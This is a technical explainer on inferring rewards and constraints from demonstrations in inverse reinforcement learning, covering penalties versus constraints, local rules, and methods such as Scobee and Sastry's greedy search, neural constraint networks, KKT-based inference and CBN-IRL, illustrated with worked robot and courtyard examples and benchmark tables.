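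If the reward can take any form and there is more than one state, the theorem's condition never holds. It can hold if the reward must be a weighted sum of chosen features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the demonstrator's behaviour determines the reward exactly if no nonzero reward built from those features equals a combination of shaping terms and constraint costs. Someone who knows the dynamics and the costs can check this by computing the ranks of a few matrices.

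They tested these ideas on a grid of 36 cells, where each move succeeded 90 per cent of the time and otherwise ended in a random neighbouring cell. Two cells had a reward of 0.5, and the agent could spend at most 2 per cent of its discounted time in each of two rectangular zones. One version of IRL included these limits and the other left them out. Each version was run with two sets of features. The first had one feature for each of the 20 boundary cells, which meets the condition above, and the second had one for each of the 36 cells, which doesn't.

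The table gives the loss from planning with the inferred reward instead of the true one. The loss is measured in average reward per step, which cannot exceed 0.5, plus an entropy bonus of at most about 1.4.

| IRL method | Loss with the original limits | Loss with the limits lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the limits, 20 features | Effectively 0 | Effectively 0 |
| Knows the limits, 36 features | Effectively 0 | 0.0017 |
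| Ignores the limits, 20 features | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limits, 36 features | 0.01 | 0.59 |

In the last row, the unconstrained method had a feature for every cell, so it could build penalties into the reward. It lost very little under the original limits, much as duality would suggest. When the limits were removed, it had the largest loss of all, presumably because the penalties were still in the reward.

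The method in the second row lost only 0.0017, even though it failed the condition for exact recovery. The theorem requires identical behaviour under every small change of dynamics and every limit, but a robot facing one particular change may need much less.

The test was also less demanding than the theory, because it changed the limits but not the dynamics. When a limit is lifted, a robot that keeps the old penalties becomes too cautious rather than dangerous. The learner also received the demonstrator's exact visiting frequencies. In a separate test with 10 to 10,000 recordings of 10,000 steps each, the method that knew the limits came steadily closer to the demonstrator's policy, while the method that ignored them kept a large error. The researchers attribute that error to the reward class, whose bounded weights probably couldn't represent the penalties.

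### Very large penalties

If a penalty of 10 is too small to offset a gain of 20, raising it to a million works for a hard constraint in a predictable environment. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the most an agent can earn from any point onwards is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A penalty above 10 will therefore deter a planner that optimises exactly, whatever shortcuts the next environment contains.

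A large penalty doesn't work for a budget. In the toll example, any penalty above 3 keeps the van off the toll road in both tasks, so it never breaks the limit but also earns nothing. The demonstrators earned averages of 0.5 and 1.5. Liu and colleagues call a budget like this a soft constraint.

When the dynamics are random, a large penalty can also keep the robot from starting the task. Suppose the clamp has a 1 per cent chance of scraping the pipe however carefully it enters, and finishing the job is worth 20. With a penalty of 10,000 for a scrape, the expected loss is 100, so the robot earns more by not starting. A limit of 2 per cent on the chance of a scrape would let it work.

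IRL is unlikely to infer the penalty of a million. Suppose the demonstrator once declined a shortcut that would have saved 5 moves. Under the maximum-entropy model with β = 1, a penalty of 10 gives that choice a probability of 99.3 per cent. A penalty of a million raises the probability to almost exactly 100 per cent, which makes the choice only 1.007 times as likely. In practice, someone has to choose the size of the penalty by hand. They must also decide which states should carry it, even though the robot was supposed to learn this.

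### Rules that hold for only part of the task

The clamp's alignment rule applies only inside the pipe, not during the approach. If the reward is a weighted sum of Park and colleagues' five features, a negative weight on angle penalises a tilted clamp everywhere, even in open space, where the demonstrator tilted it freely. A small weight allows tilting inside the pipe, while a large one gives the demonstrator's approach a low reward.

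This problem is easy to fix. The state already shows whether the clamp is inside the pipe, so one could add a feature for "angle while inside" and give it a large weight. The harder case is a state that the demonstrator uses freely in one phase but must avoid in another.

In this example, a robot fetches an open tin of paint, crossing a rug on the way out and going round it on the way back. Its recorded state contains only its position. Going round would have added 2 moves on the way out. It added 6 on the way back because the robot returned to a different door. The learner already knows both destinations and has to find one penalty, p, for crossing the rug.

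The outward crossing makes sense only if p is at most 2, and the detour on the way back only if p is at least 6, so no single value satisfies both conditions. Under the maximum-entropy model with β = 1, the best compromise is p = 4, which gives each choice a probability of 12 per cent and the pair 1.4 per cent. With no penalty on the way out and a very large one on the way back, the pair has a probability of 88 per cent, about 62 times as high.

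That failure is visible because the single reward fits the demonstration badly. If the two numbers were swapped, the detour would have taken 6 extra moves on the way out and only 2 on the way back, and any penalty p between 2 and 6 would explain both choices. The single reward would then fit well but still miss the rule, so the robot would carry paint over the rug whenever crossing saved more than p moves.

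Replacing the penalty with a constraint for the whole task doesn't solve this. A hard constraint on the rug contradicts the recording, since the demonstrator crossed it. A limit of one crossing per run is consistent with the recording, but in the original version a robot with that limit would cross on the way back, as the demonstrator avoided doing, because a crossing there saves 6 moves instead of 2. The learner needs to know which part of the task the rule applies to.

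### Adding the phase to the state

One could argue that the state was badly chosen. If it also included whether the robot was carrying paint, a single reward could penalise being on the rug with paint but not being there without it.

This holds for local constraints generally. Once the state includes a variable that shows when the rule is active, a local constraint becomes an ordinary constraint on states. The motorway example fits this pattern because a car can measure speed, traffic and weather. Where such a variable is known and easy to record, splitting the demonstration into segments may be unnecessary.

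It is hard to know which variable to add. Nobody has marked where the approach ends in the clamp recording, so the learner again faces the segmentation problem. The learner also has more to infer, because 400 positions and two phases make 800 combinations, and a single recording covers only a small fraction of them.

Adding the phase also doesn't settle how large the penalty should be. A penalty of 10 on "rug with paint" still fails when crossing the rug saves 20 moves. One could combine both repairs by using very large penalties that depend on the phase, but such a reward amounts to a less readable list of subtasks with hard constraints. Scobee and Sastry argue that a simple reward with a set of hard constraints often describes behaviour more succinctly than one elaborate reward. CBN-IRL takes this more direct approach by inferring constraints alongside the subgoals.

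### Learning constraints with ordinary IRL

The most technical defence of ordinary IRL comes from research on constraint learning. Most methods for inferring constraints nest three steps: proposing a cost function, adjusting a multiplier to enforce it, and planning under the result. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) shows that the multiplier is often redundant.

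Their setting is a single task with a known reward r. Each step is scored as r − λc, where c is a cost and λ is a multiplier. The learner searches for the c and λ that make the demonstrator's total score as high as possible relative to that of the best available policy. Only the product λc affects the score, so if the learner may multiply any candidate cost by any non-negative number, it can absorb λ into c.

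In the first toll task, the learner knows that A earns 1 and B earns 0, and sees the demonstrator take each half the time. If the learner puts a cost of c on A, the demonstrator's average score is (1 − c)/2. The best policy scores 1 − c if c is below 1, and 0 otherwise. The demonstrator therefore falls short of the best policy by |1 − c|/2, which is zero at c = 1. A learner that had fixed the cost at 0.5 would reach the same result with a multiplier of 2.

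Hugessen and colleagues also prove a stronger result. A solution to a suitably formulated ordinary IRL problem solves the constraint-learning problem if rewards and costs are both weighted sums of the same features, with unrestricted weights, and the set of policies satisfies a technical condition.

The condition on scaling excludes classifiers whose output lies between 0 and 1, which several earlier methods use to represent a constraint. Doubling an output of 0.8 gives 1.6, which such a classifier cannot produce, so the classifier can't absorb the multiplier.

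Hugessen and colleagues compared the approaches on five simulated bodies, including an ant, a swimmer and an inverted pendulum, mostly with limits on horizontal position. They measured the reward each policy collected before its first violation, and the share of runs with any violation. Their full version of IRL added separate value estimates for reward and cost, periodic resets of part of the network, and a term that discourages assigning costs to states the demonstrator visited. Averaged over the five environments, it collected significantly more reward than a standard constrained method on all four summary statistics and had significantly fewer violations on all but one. Most of the improvement over plain IRL came from the term that discourages costs on demonstrated states.

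They also trained on half-cheetah data in which 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the recordings broke the constraint. Both methods kept violations near zero, and IRL's advantage in reward was statistically significant only at 20 per cent.

These results show that ordinary IRL can compete at finding constraints, but they don't show that it is better. The two methods used different algorithms to train their policies, and results varied a good deal between runs. The constrained method performed poorly when Hugessen and colleagues ran it with their own training algorithm, so the comparison can't separate the effect of removing the multiplier from that of changing the algorithm. They draw the same cautious conclusion.

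The equivalence also holds only while the learner is inferring the constraint. In the first toll task, the learner finds a cost of 1 on A. If it subtracts that cost as a fixed penalty in the second task, where A earns 3, the van takes the toll road every day. If a constrained planner instead limits the average cost to the demonstrator's 0.5, it raises the multiplier to 3 and the van takes each road half the time. Hugessen and colleagues state that a new task needs a new multiplier, so the robot must still treat the cost as a constraint when it plans, even though their shortcut makes the constraint simpler to learn.

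In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) find a trade-off between inferring a constraint and inferring a correction to the known reward that makes the demonstrator optimal. The reward correction needs fewer samples, but the resulting policy may be unsafe in a new environment. Transferring the constraint instead can largely avoid this problem.

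Both papers also start from a known reward r, so the learner can recover the cost c by subtracting the inferred score r − c from r. Without r, ordinary IRL returns only the combined score, which doesn't show whether the demonstrator avoided something because of a rule or a dislike.

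## Inferring a constraint from what the demonstrator avoided

If we know what a demonstrator was trying to maximise, we can work out which routes would have scored better than the one they took. If a better route existed, a constraint may have ruled it out. The clamp's pass along a straight pipe gives no evidence of a constraint, because no shorter route existed.

The demonstrator may not have taken the shortcut even though no constraint ruled it out. Perhaps they didn't notice it, or cared about something missing from the nominal reward, which is the reward the learner takes as given. A wrong nominal reward can therefore lead the learner to infer wrong constraints.

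### Better routes that the demonstrator didn't take

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turned this idea into an algorithm. The learner knows the reward of every trajectory, the dynamics, the robot's control limits, and the start and goal. Any trajectory that meets these known requirements and has a higher reward than an optimal demonstration must break the unknown constraint, because otherwise the demonstration wouldn't have been optimal.

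The algorithm finds such trajectories with hit-and-run sampling. It starts from one lower-cost trajectory, picks a random direction in the space of trajectories, and moves a random distance that way without leaving the set of lower-cost trajectories. After many repetitions, the samples cover the set evenly.

The algorithm then divides the space into cells and tries to label each one safe or unsafe. Every cell that a demonstration touched must be safe, and every trajectory that would have scored better on the demonstrator's objective must touch at least one unsafe cell. Finding these labels is an integer program, a search for whole numbers (here 0 or 1) that satisfy a list of conditions.

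Suppose someone walks across a courtyard. Going straight across the lawn takes 2 minutes, and the paths around the left and right sides each take 4. The walker takes the left path. The straight route crosses the entrance, two squares of lawn and the exit. The walker used the entrance and exit, so at least one of the lawn squares must be unsafe, but we can't tell which. If another route faster than the left path crosses only the first lawn square and otherwise stays on squares the walker used, then the first square must be unsafe, but the second could still be safe or unsafe.

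Chou and colleagues show that their method can recover part of the unsafe region with a guarantee. They also allow for a demonstrator who is up to a known percentage worse than optimal. If the 4-minute walk may be up to 25 per cent longer than the best permitted one, the best permitted one takes at least 3.2 minutes, so only routes quicker than that are certainly forbidden.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019), no longer requires an explicit formula for the dynamics. It also uses the fact that short unsafe trajectories are less ambiguous than long ones. If the learner finds a more efficient way to cover ten seconds of the demonstration, the unsafe cell must be somewhere along that short alternative path.

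### Ranking constraints by likelihood

Many labellings can satisfy the integer program. Scobee and Sastry object that the 2018 method gives no principled way to rank them, and they use the maximum-entropy model to provide one.

The method starts from a nominal MDP, which has the nominal reward and lacks only the constraints. This MDP may be a generic model, such as one that covers every kind of car, or a record of a particular system before something changed. The method considers three kinds of constraint. A state constraint forbids one state, an action constraint forbids one action everywhere, and a feature constraint forbids every state-action pair in which some feature is present. To impose a constraint, the algorithm deletes the forbidden actions from each state. If this leaves a state with no actions, the algorithm also deletes every action that leads there, and it repeats this step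 until nothing changes.

For a set of constraints C, let Z(C) be the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all trajectories τ that C still permits. (The factor β from the earlier formula is now part of R.) If the N demonstrations in the data D are independent and C permits all of them, then

P(D | C) = exp(total reward of the demonstrations) / Z(C)ᴺ.

If C forbids even one demonstration, the probability is zero.

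Scobee and Sastry treat all candidate constraints as equally likely beforehand, so the most probable constraint maximises this expression. The demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, so only Z(C) depends on the constraint. The most probable constraint therefore makes Z(C) as small as possible without forbidding a demonstration. It does this by ruling out the trajectories with the greatest total probability under the nominal model.

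If each minute in the courtyard subtracts 1 point, the three routes have rewards of −2, −4 and −4. Their exponentials are 0.135, 0.018 and 0.018, which sum to Z = 0.172. Under the nominal model, the lawn has a probability of 79 per cent and each path about 11 per cent. Forbidding the lawn raises the probability of the left path to 50 per cent, which makes the demonstration almost five times as likely.

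If we add a fourth route that goes all the way round the building and takes 8 minutes, the nominal model gives it a probability of only 0.2 per cent. Forbidding it raises the probability of the left path from 0.1063 to 0.1065. The demonstration would provide almost no evidence of a locked gate on the long route, because hardly anyone would go that way even if the gate were open. The same is true of any constraint on behaviour that the demonstrator would be very unlikely to choose anyway.

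### Forbidding everything unseen

Once the lawn is out of bounds, forbidding the right-hand path raises the probability of the demonstration again, from 0.5 to 1, the maximum. But the walker had to choose one of two equally good paths, so choosing the left one is little evidence that the right one was forbidden.

In general, if the learner can forbid any combination of state-action pairs, the likelihood is highest when it forbids everything that doesn't appear in the demonstrations. These constraints fit the demonstrations perfectly but are useless, because a robot that obeyed them could do little more than replay what it had seen.

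Scobee and Sastry discuss three remedies. One is to choose from a library of plausible constraints drawn up in advance. Another is to penalise a set of constraints for its size, but then the algorithm may have to compare a huge number of sets. A 9-by-9 grid with eight actions and two special features has 91 individual constraints, which form about 2.5 × 10²⁷ possible sets.

They choose the third, adding constraints one at a time and stopping early. In each round, the algorithm calculates what share of trajectories would break each candidate constraint at least once. They modified the standard calculation, which gives the expected number of visits and so would count a trajectory twice if it crossed the same square twice. The algorithm then discards the candidates that any demonstration breaks, adds the remaining one with the largest share, and recalculates.

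This greedy search can miss the best combination, but after i rounds it has removed at least a fraction 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best set of i constraints would remove. That fraction is 75 per cent after two rounds and 70 per cent after three, and it never falls below about 63 per cent. At each round, adding all i constraints in the best set would close the gap between what the search has removed so far and what the best set would remove. At least one of them would therefore close at least 1/i of the gap. The greedy choice does at least as well, so each round leaves at most (i − 1)/i of the gap.

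The bound concerns the amount of probability removed, not whether the constraints are real. Forbidding the right-hand path also removes a lot of probability.

### When to stop

The search stops when the next constraint would barely improve the fit. Scobee and Sastry measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrated trajectories and the model's predictions, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. They chose to add a constraint only if it reduces the divergence by more than 0.1.

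Their formulas imply that the reduction equals log Z before the constraint minus log Z after it. If the constraint removes a share m of the remaining probability, the reduction is −log(1 − m). A threshold of 0.1 therefore accepts any constraint that no demonstration has broken and that removes more than about 9.5 per cent of the remaining probability.

In the courtyard, forbidding the lawn reduces the divergence by about 1.5, and forbidding the right-hand path reduces it by a further 0.7. With a single demonstration, the algorithm accepts both constraints. It then stops, because forbidding the long way round would reduce the divergence by only another 0.02. The constraint on the lawn is plausible, but the one on the right-hand path is probably false.

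More demonstrations help because they rule out false candidates. Suppose the algorithm has found all the real constraints, and 10 per cent of permitted trajectories cross a certain harmless square, which is enough to pass the threshold. A single demonstration has a 90 per cent chance of missing the square, in which case the algorithm forbids it. The chance that every demonstration misses it falls to 35 per cent with ten independent demonstrations and 0.5 per cent with fifty.

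### Tests on a grid and with people

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid where an agent travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right by the shortest route it could. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm found a forbidden feature, then a forbidden action, then forbidden states, all of which were real constraints. It missed others, including a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right would rarely make that move even if it were allowed.

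They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, with ten fresh samples for each setting. False positives became more common as the threshold fell and less common as demonstrations were added. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model's predictions matched the data closely, but many of its constraints were false. When there is little data, a good fit is therefore weak evidence that the constraints are right.

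In the second test, 16 volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm treated the floor as a grid of one-foot squares and considered only state constraints. It correctly placed an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it also marked three squares that weren't part of the obstacle. It left some of the obstacle's squares unmarked because the ones it had marked already made the rest unlikely to be visited. Lowering the threshold would have filled in the obstacle at the risk of marking more squares outside it.

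The researchers had an unusually good nominal reward for this test because they inferred it by ordinary IRL from walks across the same floor without the obstacle, so only the constraint had changed. A robot that watches someone work in an unfamiliar kitchen has no recording of the same task without the constraint.

The method also rejects a constraint completely if any demonstration violates it, even if only one demonstration out of a hundred crosses the lawn. It can reject local constraints for the same reason, since a demonstrator may freely enter the forbidden place during another part of the task, as with the rug in the paint example.

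### Constraints as neural networks

A list of forbidden states is impractical when states are continuous, so Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a neural network. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the network gives each state-action pair a number φ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be permitted. The product of these numbers along a trajectory replaces the yes-or-no test of whether the trajectory is feasible.

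Training alternates between two phases. First, the agent learns a policy that collects as much reward as it can under the current constraint. Then an update to the network raises φ on the demonstrated steps and lowers it on the steps the agent took. The changes tend to cancel on steps that appear in both. In the courtyard, the agent starts by crossing the lawn, φ falls there, and the agent tries something else. An extra term penalises low values of φ, which makes the network less likely to rule out everything absent from the demonstration.

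Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, argue that the product can be both too strict and too lax. It is too strict because one doubtful step gives the whole trajectory a low feasibility, so an agent that has made one bad step has little reason to return to safety. Long trajectories also get a low feasibility even if every step looks safe. With φ = 0.99 at each step, a trajectory of 100 steps has a feasibility of only 37 per cent.

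It's too lax when the network's prediction is uncertain for a step that brings a high reward. In the maximum-entropy formula, a step with φ = 0.5 halves a trajectory's weight, the same as losing only 0.69 points of reward. If the lawn contains one such step and every other step is certainly safe, crossing the lawn is still 3.7 times as probable as taking the left path.

Papadopoulos and Vouros's algorithm, SafeQIL, scores individual steps instead. An action's Q-value includes the task reward in states that resemble the demonstrations and a penalty elsewhere. When the agent visits an unfamiliar state, training lowers any Q-value that exceeds the value estimated for the closest demonstrated state. The agent can then earn more by returning to familiar states. SafeQIL doesn't infer the constraint itself, so there is no explicit rule to inspect.

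### Keeping several explanations open

Maximum likelihood picks one answer, even when the evidence for it is thin. A Bayesian method instead gives each possible constraint a probability.

In the three-route courtyard, suppose we start by giving the lawn and the right-hand path each an independent 10 per cent chance of being forbidden. After we see one person take the left path, the probability rises to 36 per cent for the lawn but only 14 per cent for the right-hand path. If a second person takes the right-hand path, its probability of being forbidden drops to zero, and the lawn's rises to 71 per cent. The greedy search would have forbidden both the lawn and the right-hand path after the first walk.

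The answer depends on the prior. If we had started at 50 per cent for each, the first walk would have raised the probabilities to 87 and 65 per cent.

Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) computed posteriors over constraints for problems with discrete states. Liu, Luo and colleagues extend this to continuous states by giving φ a beta distribution at each state-action pair. A beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters. When both are 2, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.22; when both are 20, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 0.08. The network's output can therefore distinguish a lack of evidence about whether something is allowed from a borderline case, which a single value of 0.5 cannot do. Calculating the posterior exactly isn't feasible here, so the method approximates it with variational inference. The agent must then satisfy constraints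 sampled from this distribution, which makes it more cautious where the evidence is weak.

### Demonstrators who sometimes break the rule

A soft constraint, like the toll budget, can tolerate an occasional violation. Kim and colleagues (2023) give one way to learn such a constraint, which *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) describes and builds on. The learner looks for the cost function under which its own policy's cost exceeds the demonstrator's by the most. It then finds the best policy that keeps this cost below a limit, and repeats both steps.

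Suppose that 5 out of 100 people cross the lawn, while the nominal model predicts 79. Scobee and Sastry's method would drop the lawn constraint because of those five. The averaging method compares the crossing rate under its own policy, 0.79, with the demonstrators' rate, 0.05, and the gap makes the lawn an obvious candidate for a constraint. With a limit of 0.05, the learner crosses the lawn about as often as the demonstrators did.

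But the average doesn't show whether those five people had permission. If they were breaking the rule, a robot that copies their rate is breaking it too, so someone still has to decide whether the 5 per cent rate is acceptable or a mistake.

### What the benchmark found

Researchers used to test these methods in environments they designed themselves, which made the results hard to compare. Liu, Luo and colleagues built a common benchmark with five simulated robots and two motorway driving tasks. The robots had to stay on one side of a line. Cars had to stay below 40 metres per second in one driving task and at least 20 metres from other vehicles in the other. The traffic came from recordings of German motorways, but the demonstrations came from agents trained with the true constraint, because nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers follow.

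The benchmark compares four methods. The penalty method trains a classifier to tell demonstrated steps from the agent's own and subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the classifier detects a violation. The classifier method uses a similar classifier as a constraint. The maximum-entropy method is the neural method described above, and the variational method is its Bayesian version. The table shows the percentage of test runs in which the learned policy broke the true constraint.

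| Environment | Penalty | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0 | 47 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 58 | 73 | 39 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 84 | 88 | 59 |
| Motorway speed | 14 | 33 | 31 | 24 |
| Motorway distance | 19 | 33 | 41 | 31 |

No method did best on every task, and results varied a good deal between runs. The pendulum task was hard for all four methods. Its reward is up to ten times as high on the left, and the strip that earns the full reward without breaking the constraint is only 0.005 units wide.

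A low violation rate can mean that the agent isn't getting much done. On the motorway, the penalty method broke the constraints least often, but it left the road much more often than the other methods. Its average rewards before any violation were about −19 and −17, compared with −1 and 5 for the variational method.

The researchers also added constraint violations to 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the half-cheetah demonstrations. The learned policies broke the constraint more often as that share rose. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust, but it too got much worse at 80 per cent. Random noise in the dynamics did little harm until it became large, and a moderate amount reduced violations for two of the methods by making their constraints stricter.

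I find the smallest test in the benchmark, a 7-by-7 grid with four layouts, the most informative because the researchers could compare the learned constraints directly with the true ones. Three of the methods matched the demonstrator's policy well, but in most layouts they recovered constraints larger than the true ones. The terms meant to keep the constraints small had limited effect. Methods with good scores elsewhere in the benchmark may therefore also have learned constraints that are too broad, because the scores measure only behaviour in the training task.

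Several recent proposals try to get more information from safe demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses new start and goal points for the demonstrator. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations from experts who share constraints but have different objectives. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) adds counterfactual regularisation.

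### Finding where the boundary lies

When the cost is smooth, the learner can compare the demonstration with small changes to it rather than with whole alternative routes. Suppose a demonstrator wants to get as close as possible to position 5, with cost (x − 5)², but stops at 3. The slope of the cost there is −4, so going further would have lowered the cost. Something must have offset that slope, and a constraint x ≤ 3 would do so. If the demonstrator had stopped at 5, the slope would be zero and there would be no sign of a constraint.

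This reasoning uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which an optimal solution to a constrained problem satisfies under fairly general assumptions. At such a solution, the gradient of the cost balances the gradients of the constraints, each weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. A constraint's multiplier can be nonzero only where the solution touches that constraint.

Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, use these conditions to infer straight-edged constraints for systems with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. The number of constraints and the recorded states that touch each one are usually unknown. If both were known, the learner could solve for the constraints exactly, much as two points determine a line. Their algorithm instead looks for the constraint and multipliers that come closest to satisfying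 the conditions, alternately fixing one and solving for the other. This converges, though not necessarily to the best answer. When the number of constraints is unknown, the algorithm adds them one at a time until the fit stops improving much.

In a two-dimensional navigation task with two constraints, ten demonstrations gave more accurate results than one. With a single noisy demonstration, the algorithm sometimes misplaced one of the boundaries. But it recovered more of the safe region than a later method by Chou and colleagues, which could identify only rectangles around the recorded paths. The two methods misclassified unsafe space as safe about equally rarely. In a simulated robot-arm task, even one demonstration gave good results.

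However, the test conditions were favourable. Papadimitriou and Li chose starting points from which the demonstrations would encounter the constraints, and they gave the algorithm the right family of shapes. By default, the algorithm also adds at least one constraint, even when none exists.

### Using a learned constraint as a safety filter

Yang and Sibai use an inferred constraint to build a safety filter for a reference controller that heads for the goal without regard for safety. The learner is given this controller and demonstrations that follow it except where doing so would be dangerous. It infers a constraint from the differences and uses it to label simulated states as safe or unsafe. It then uses these labels to train a neural control barrier function, which is positive in safe states. The filter uses this function to keep the system in the safe region while changing the reference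 controller's actions as little as possible.

The table compares these filters with ones trained on the true labels, in four simulated tasks.

| Task | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, inferred labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car with limited steering | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
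| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

In the first three tasks, inferring the constraint worked almost as well as knowing it. The quadrotor collided far more often, partly because of a shortcut that speeds up training. Without the shortcut, its collision rate fell to 9.3 per cent, still about six times the rate with true labels. Two earlier methods that learn barrier functions from demonstrations had collision rates of 66 and 75 per cent on this task.

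The filters depend heavily on the cut-off between safe and unsafe, and Yang and Sibai used values from 0.3 to 0.6 in different tasks. They suggest choosing the cut-off by testing on validation data, which is harder if nobody knows the true constraint. In the point-robot task, the learned constraint correctly marked the obstacle as unsafe, but it also marked open space that none of the 150 demonstrations passed through.

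## Inferring subgoals and local constraints together

The constraint-learning methods described so far assume that the demonstrator's objective is known, and most also assume that constraints hold for the whole task. CBN-IRL, which Park and colleagues designed for tasks like the clamp example, makes neither assumption. It jointly infers a separate subgoal and constraint for each segment of the demonstration.

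Inferring subgoals and constraints together is difficult because of the ambiguity between rewards and constraints described earlier, which is why *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) takes the reward as given. CBN-IRL limits the ambiguity by allowing only very simple constraints and keeping BN-IRL's simple subgoal rewards. Liu and colleagues point out that dividing the trajectory into segments also makes each segment's constraint easier to infer.

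### A band around the average

A local constraint is one that is active only during some segments. CBN-IRL builds it from tests on single features. For feature i, a state s passes the test if

|fᵢ(s) − f̂ᵢ| ≤ ζ,

where fᵢ(s) is the feature's value in that state, f̂ᵢ is its average over the recorded states in the segment, and ζ (zeta) is a tolerance. The segment's constraint is the conjunction of its active tests, so a state is permitted only if it passes all of them.

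Suppose the clamp recording has twelve states. During the approach, the angle between clamp and pipe is 40, 31, 22, 12 and then 4 degrees. Inside the pipe it is 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 degrees. The average inside is 1 degree, so with ζ = 2 the constraint permits any angle up to 3 degrees, and all seven states inside the pipe satisfy it.

If all twelve states were in one segment, the average would be 9.7 degrees and the band would run from 7.7 to 11.7, which includes none of the recorded states. Raising ζ to 31 would widen the band enough to include them all, but would also let the robot tilt the clamp by 40 degrees inside the pipe. The constraint is useful only if the algorithm divides the recording in roughly the right place.

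The test also limits a feature in both directions, but many real rules limit it in only one. If the rule is to stay at least 10 cm from a wall, and the demonstrator stays 13 cm away on average, a ζ of 3 cm gives a band from 10 to 16 cm. The robot then treats 20 cm as forbidden, even though that distance is safe.

### Removing the forbidden moves

The constraint affects the demonstrator's predicted behaviour through the dynamics. Let T(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. CBN-IRL replaces it with a truncated version:

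T_c(s, a, s′) = 0 if s′ breaks the constraint, and

T_c(s, a, s′) = T(s, a, s′) / Σ T(s, a, s″) otherwise,

where the sum runs over every permitted state s″. For example, suppose a move reaches the intended state with probability 0.8 and the states to its left and right with probability 0.1 each. If the state on the left is forbidden, the other two probabilities become 0.89 and 0.11.

This rescaling can make predictions misleading when the dynamics are random. Suppose an action has a 90 per cent chance of knocking the clamp against the pipe and a 10 per cent chance of reaching a permitted state. After truncation, the model predicts that the action always reaches the permitted state. The maximum-entropy trajectory formula treated lucky outcomes similarly. The error matters little for an arm that reliably goes where its controller sends it, but a planner using these dynamics on a slippery floor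 would badly underestimate the risk.

### Sampling subtasks and labels

CBN-IRL keeps BN-IRL's segment labels zᵢ but gives each segment a hidden pair θⱼ = (gⱼ, cⱼ) of a subgoal and a constraint. Using blocked Gibbs sampling, the algorithm draws each segment's subgoal and constraint together while holding the labels fixed, then redraws the labels while holding the pairs fixed. Drawing the pair together helps because a subgoal may explain the moves well only with the right constraint.

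The probability of giving observation i the label j is proportional to

P(aᵢ | sᵢ, gⱼ, cⱼ) × (prior probability of segment j).

The prior is BN-IRL's Chinese restaurant process, and the first factor is the same softmax, with action values calculated under the truncated dynamics. To draw a new pair for a segment, the algorithm multiplies the probabilities of all the segment's actions and weights the result by the prior on pairs. (The paper prints a sum in this formula, but independent observations require a product, which the paper uses in its formula for BN-IRL.) As in BN-IRL, the algorithm reports the most frequent combination, which Park and colleagues justify with Michini and How's convergence theorem.

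The evidence for an alignment constraint comes from almost equally good moves that the demonstrator never made. It can't come from the demonstrator avoiding a shorter route, because the clamp had no shorter route through the straight pipe.

Suppose that at each step inside the pipe the clamp can go straight ahead, back up, or go ahead while tilting slightly in one of eight directions. Let Q be 0.9 for going straight, 0.88 for each tilted move and 0.73 for backing up. With α = 10 and no constraint, the model gives the straight move a probability of only 13 per cent, because there are so many tilted moves. The alignment constraint forbids the tilted moves, so they yield no reward and their Q falls to zero, which raises the straight move's probability to 84 per cent. Over seven such moves, the constraint makes the recording about 500,000 times as likely.

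The same evidence can show where to divide the recording. Suppose the clamp travels in a straight line, so a single subgoal at the far end explains the motion as well as two subgoals would. With η = 1, the prior probability of putting the first five moves in one segment and the last seven in another is about 2,300 times lower than that of a single segment. The extra segment also needs a subgoal and a constraint, which lowers the probability by another factor of 24 if there are twelve equally likely subgoals and the constraint is equally likely to be on or off. Together, these factors make the odds about 55,000 to 1 against dividing the recording. But only the divided recording allows a tight constraint on angle, and the factor of 500,000 changes the odds to about 9 to 1 in favour. An algorithm that used only the direction of motion would not favour the division.

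The same calculation also supports a constraint on any feature that happened to stay constant. If the straight pipe lay flat on a table, the clamp's height never changed while it was inside. If height had been one of the features, CBN-IRL could have inferred a rule to keep it constant, and the robot would then have been unable to follow a pipe that bends upwards. Park and colleagues avoid this by using only coordinate-free features, which measure where the clamp is relative to other objects instead of where it is in the room.

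### All the consistent features or none

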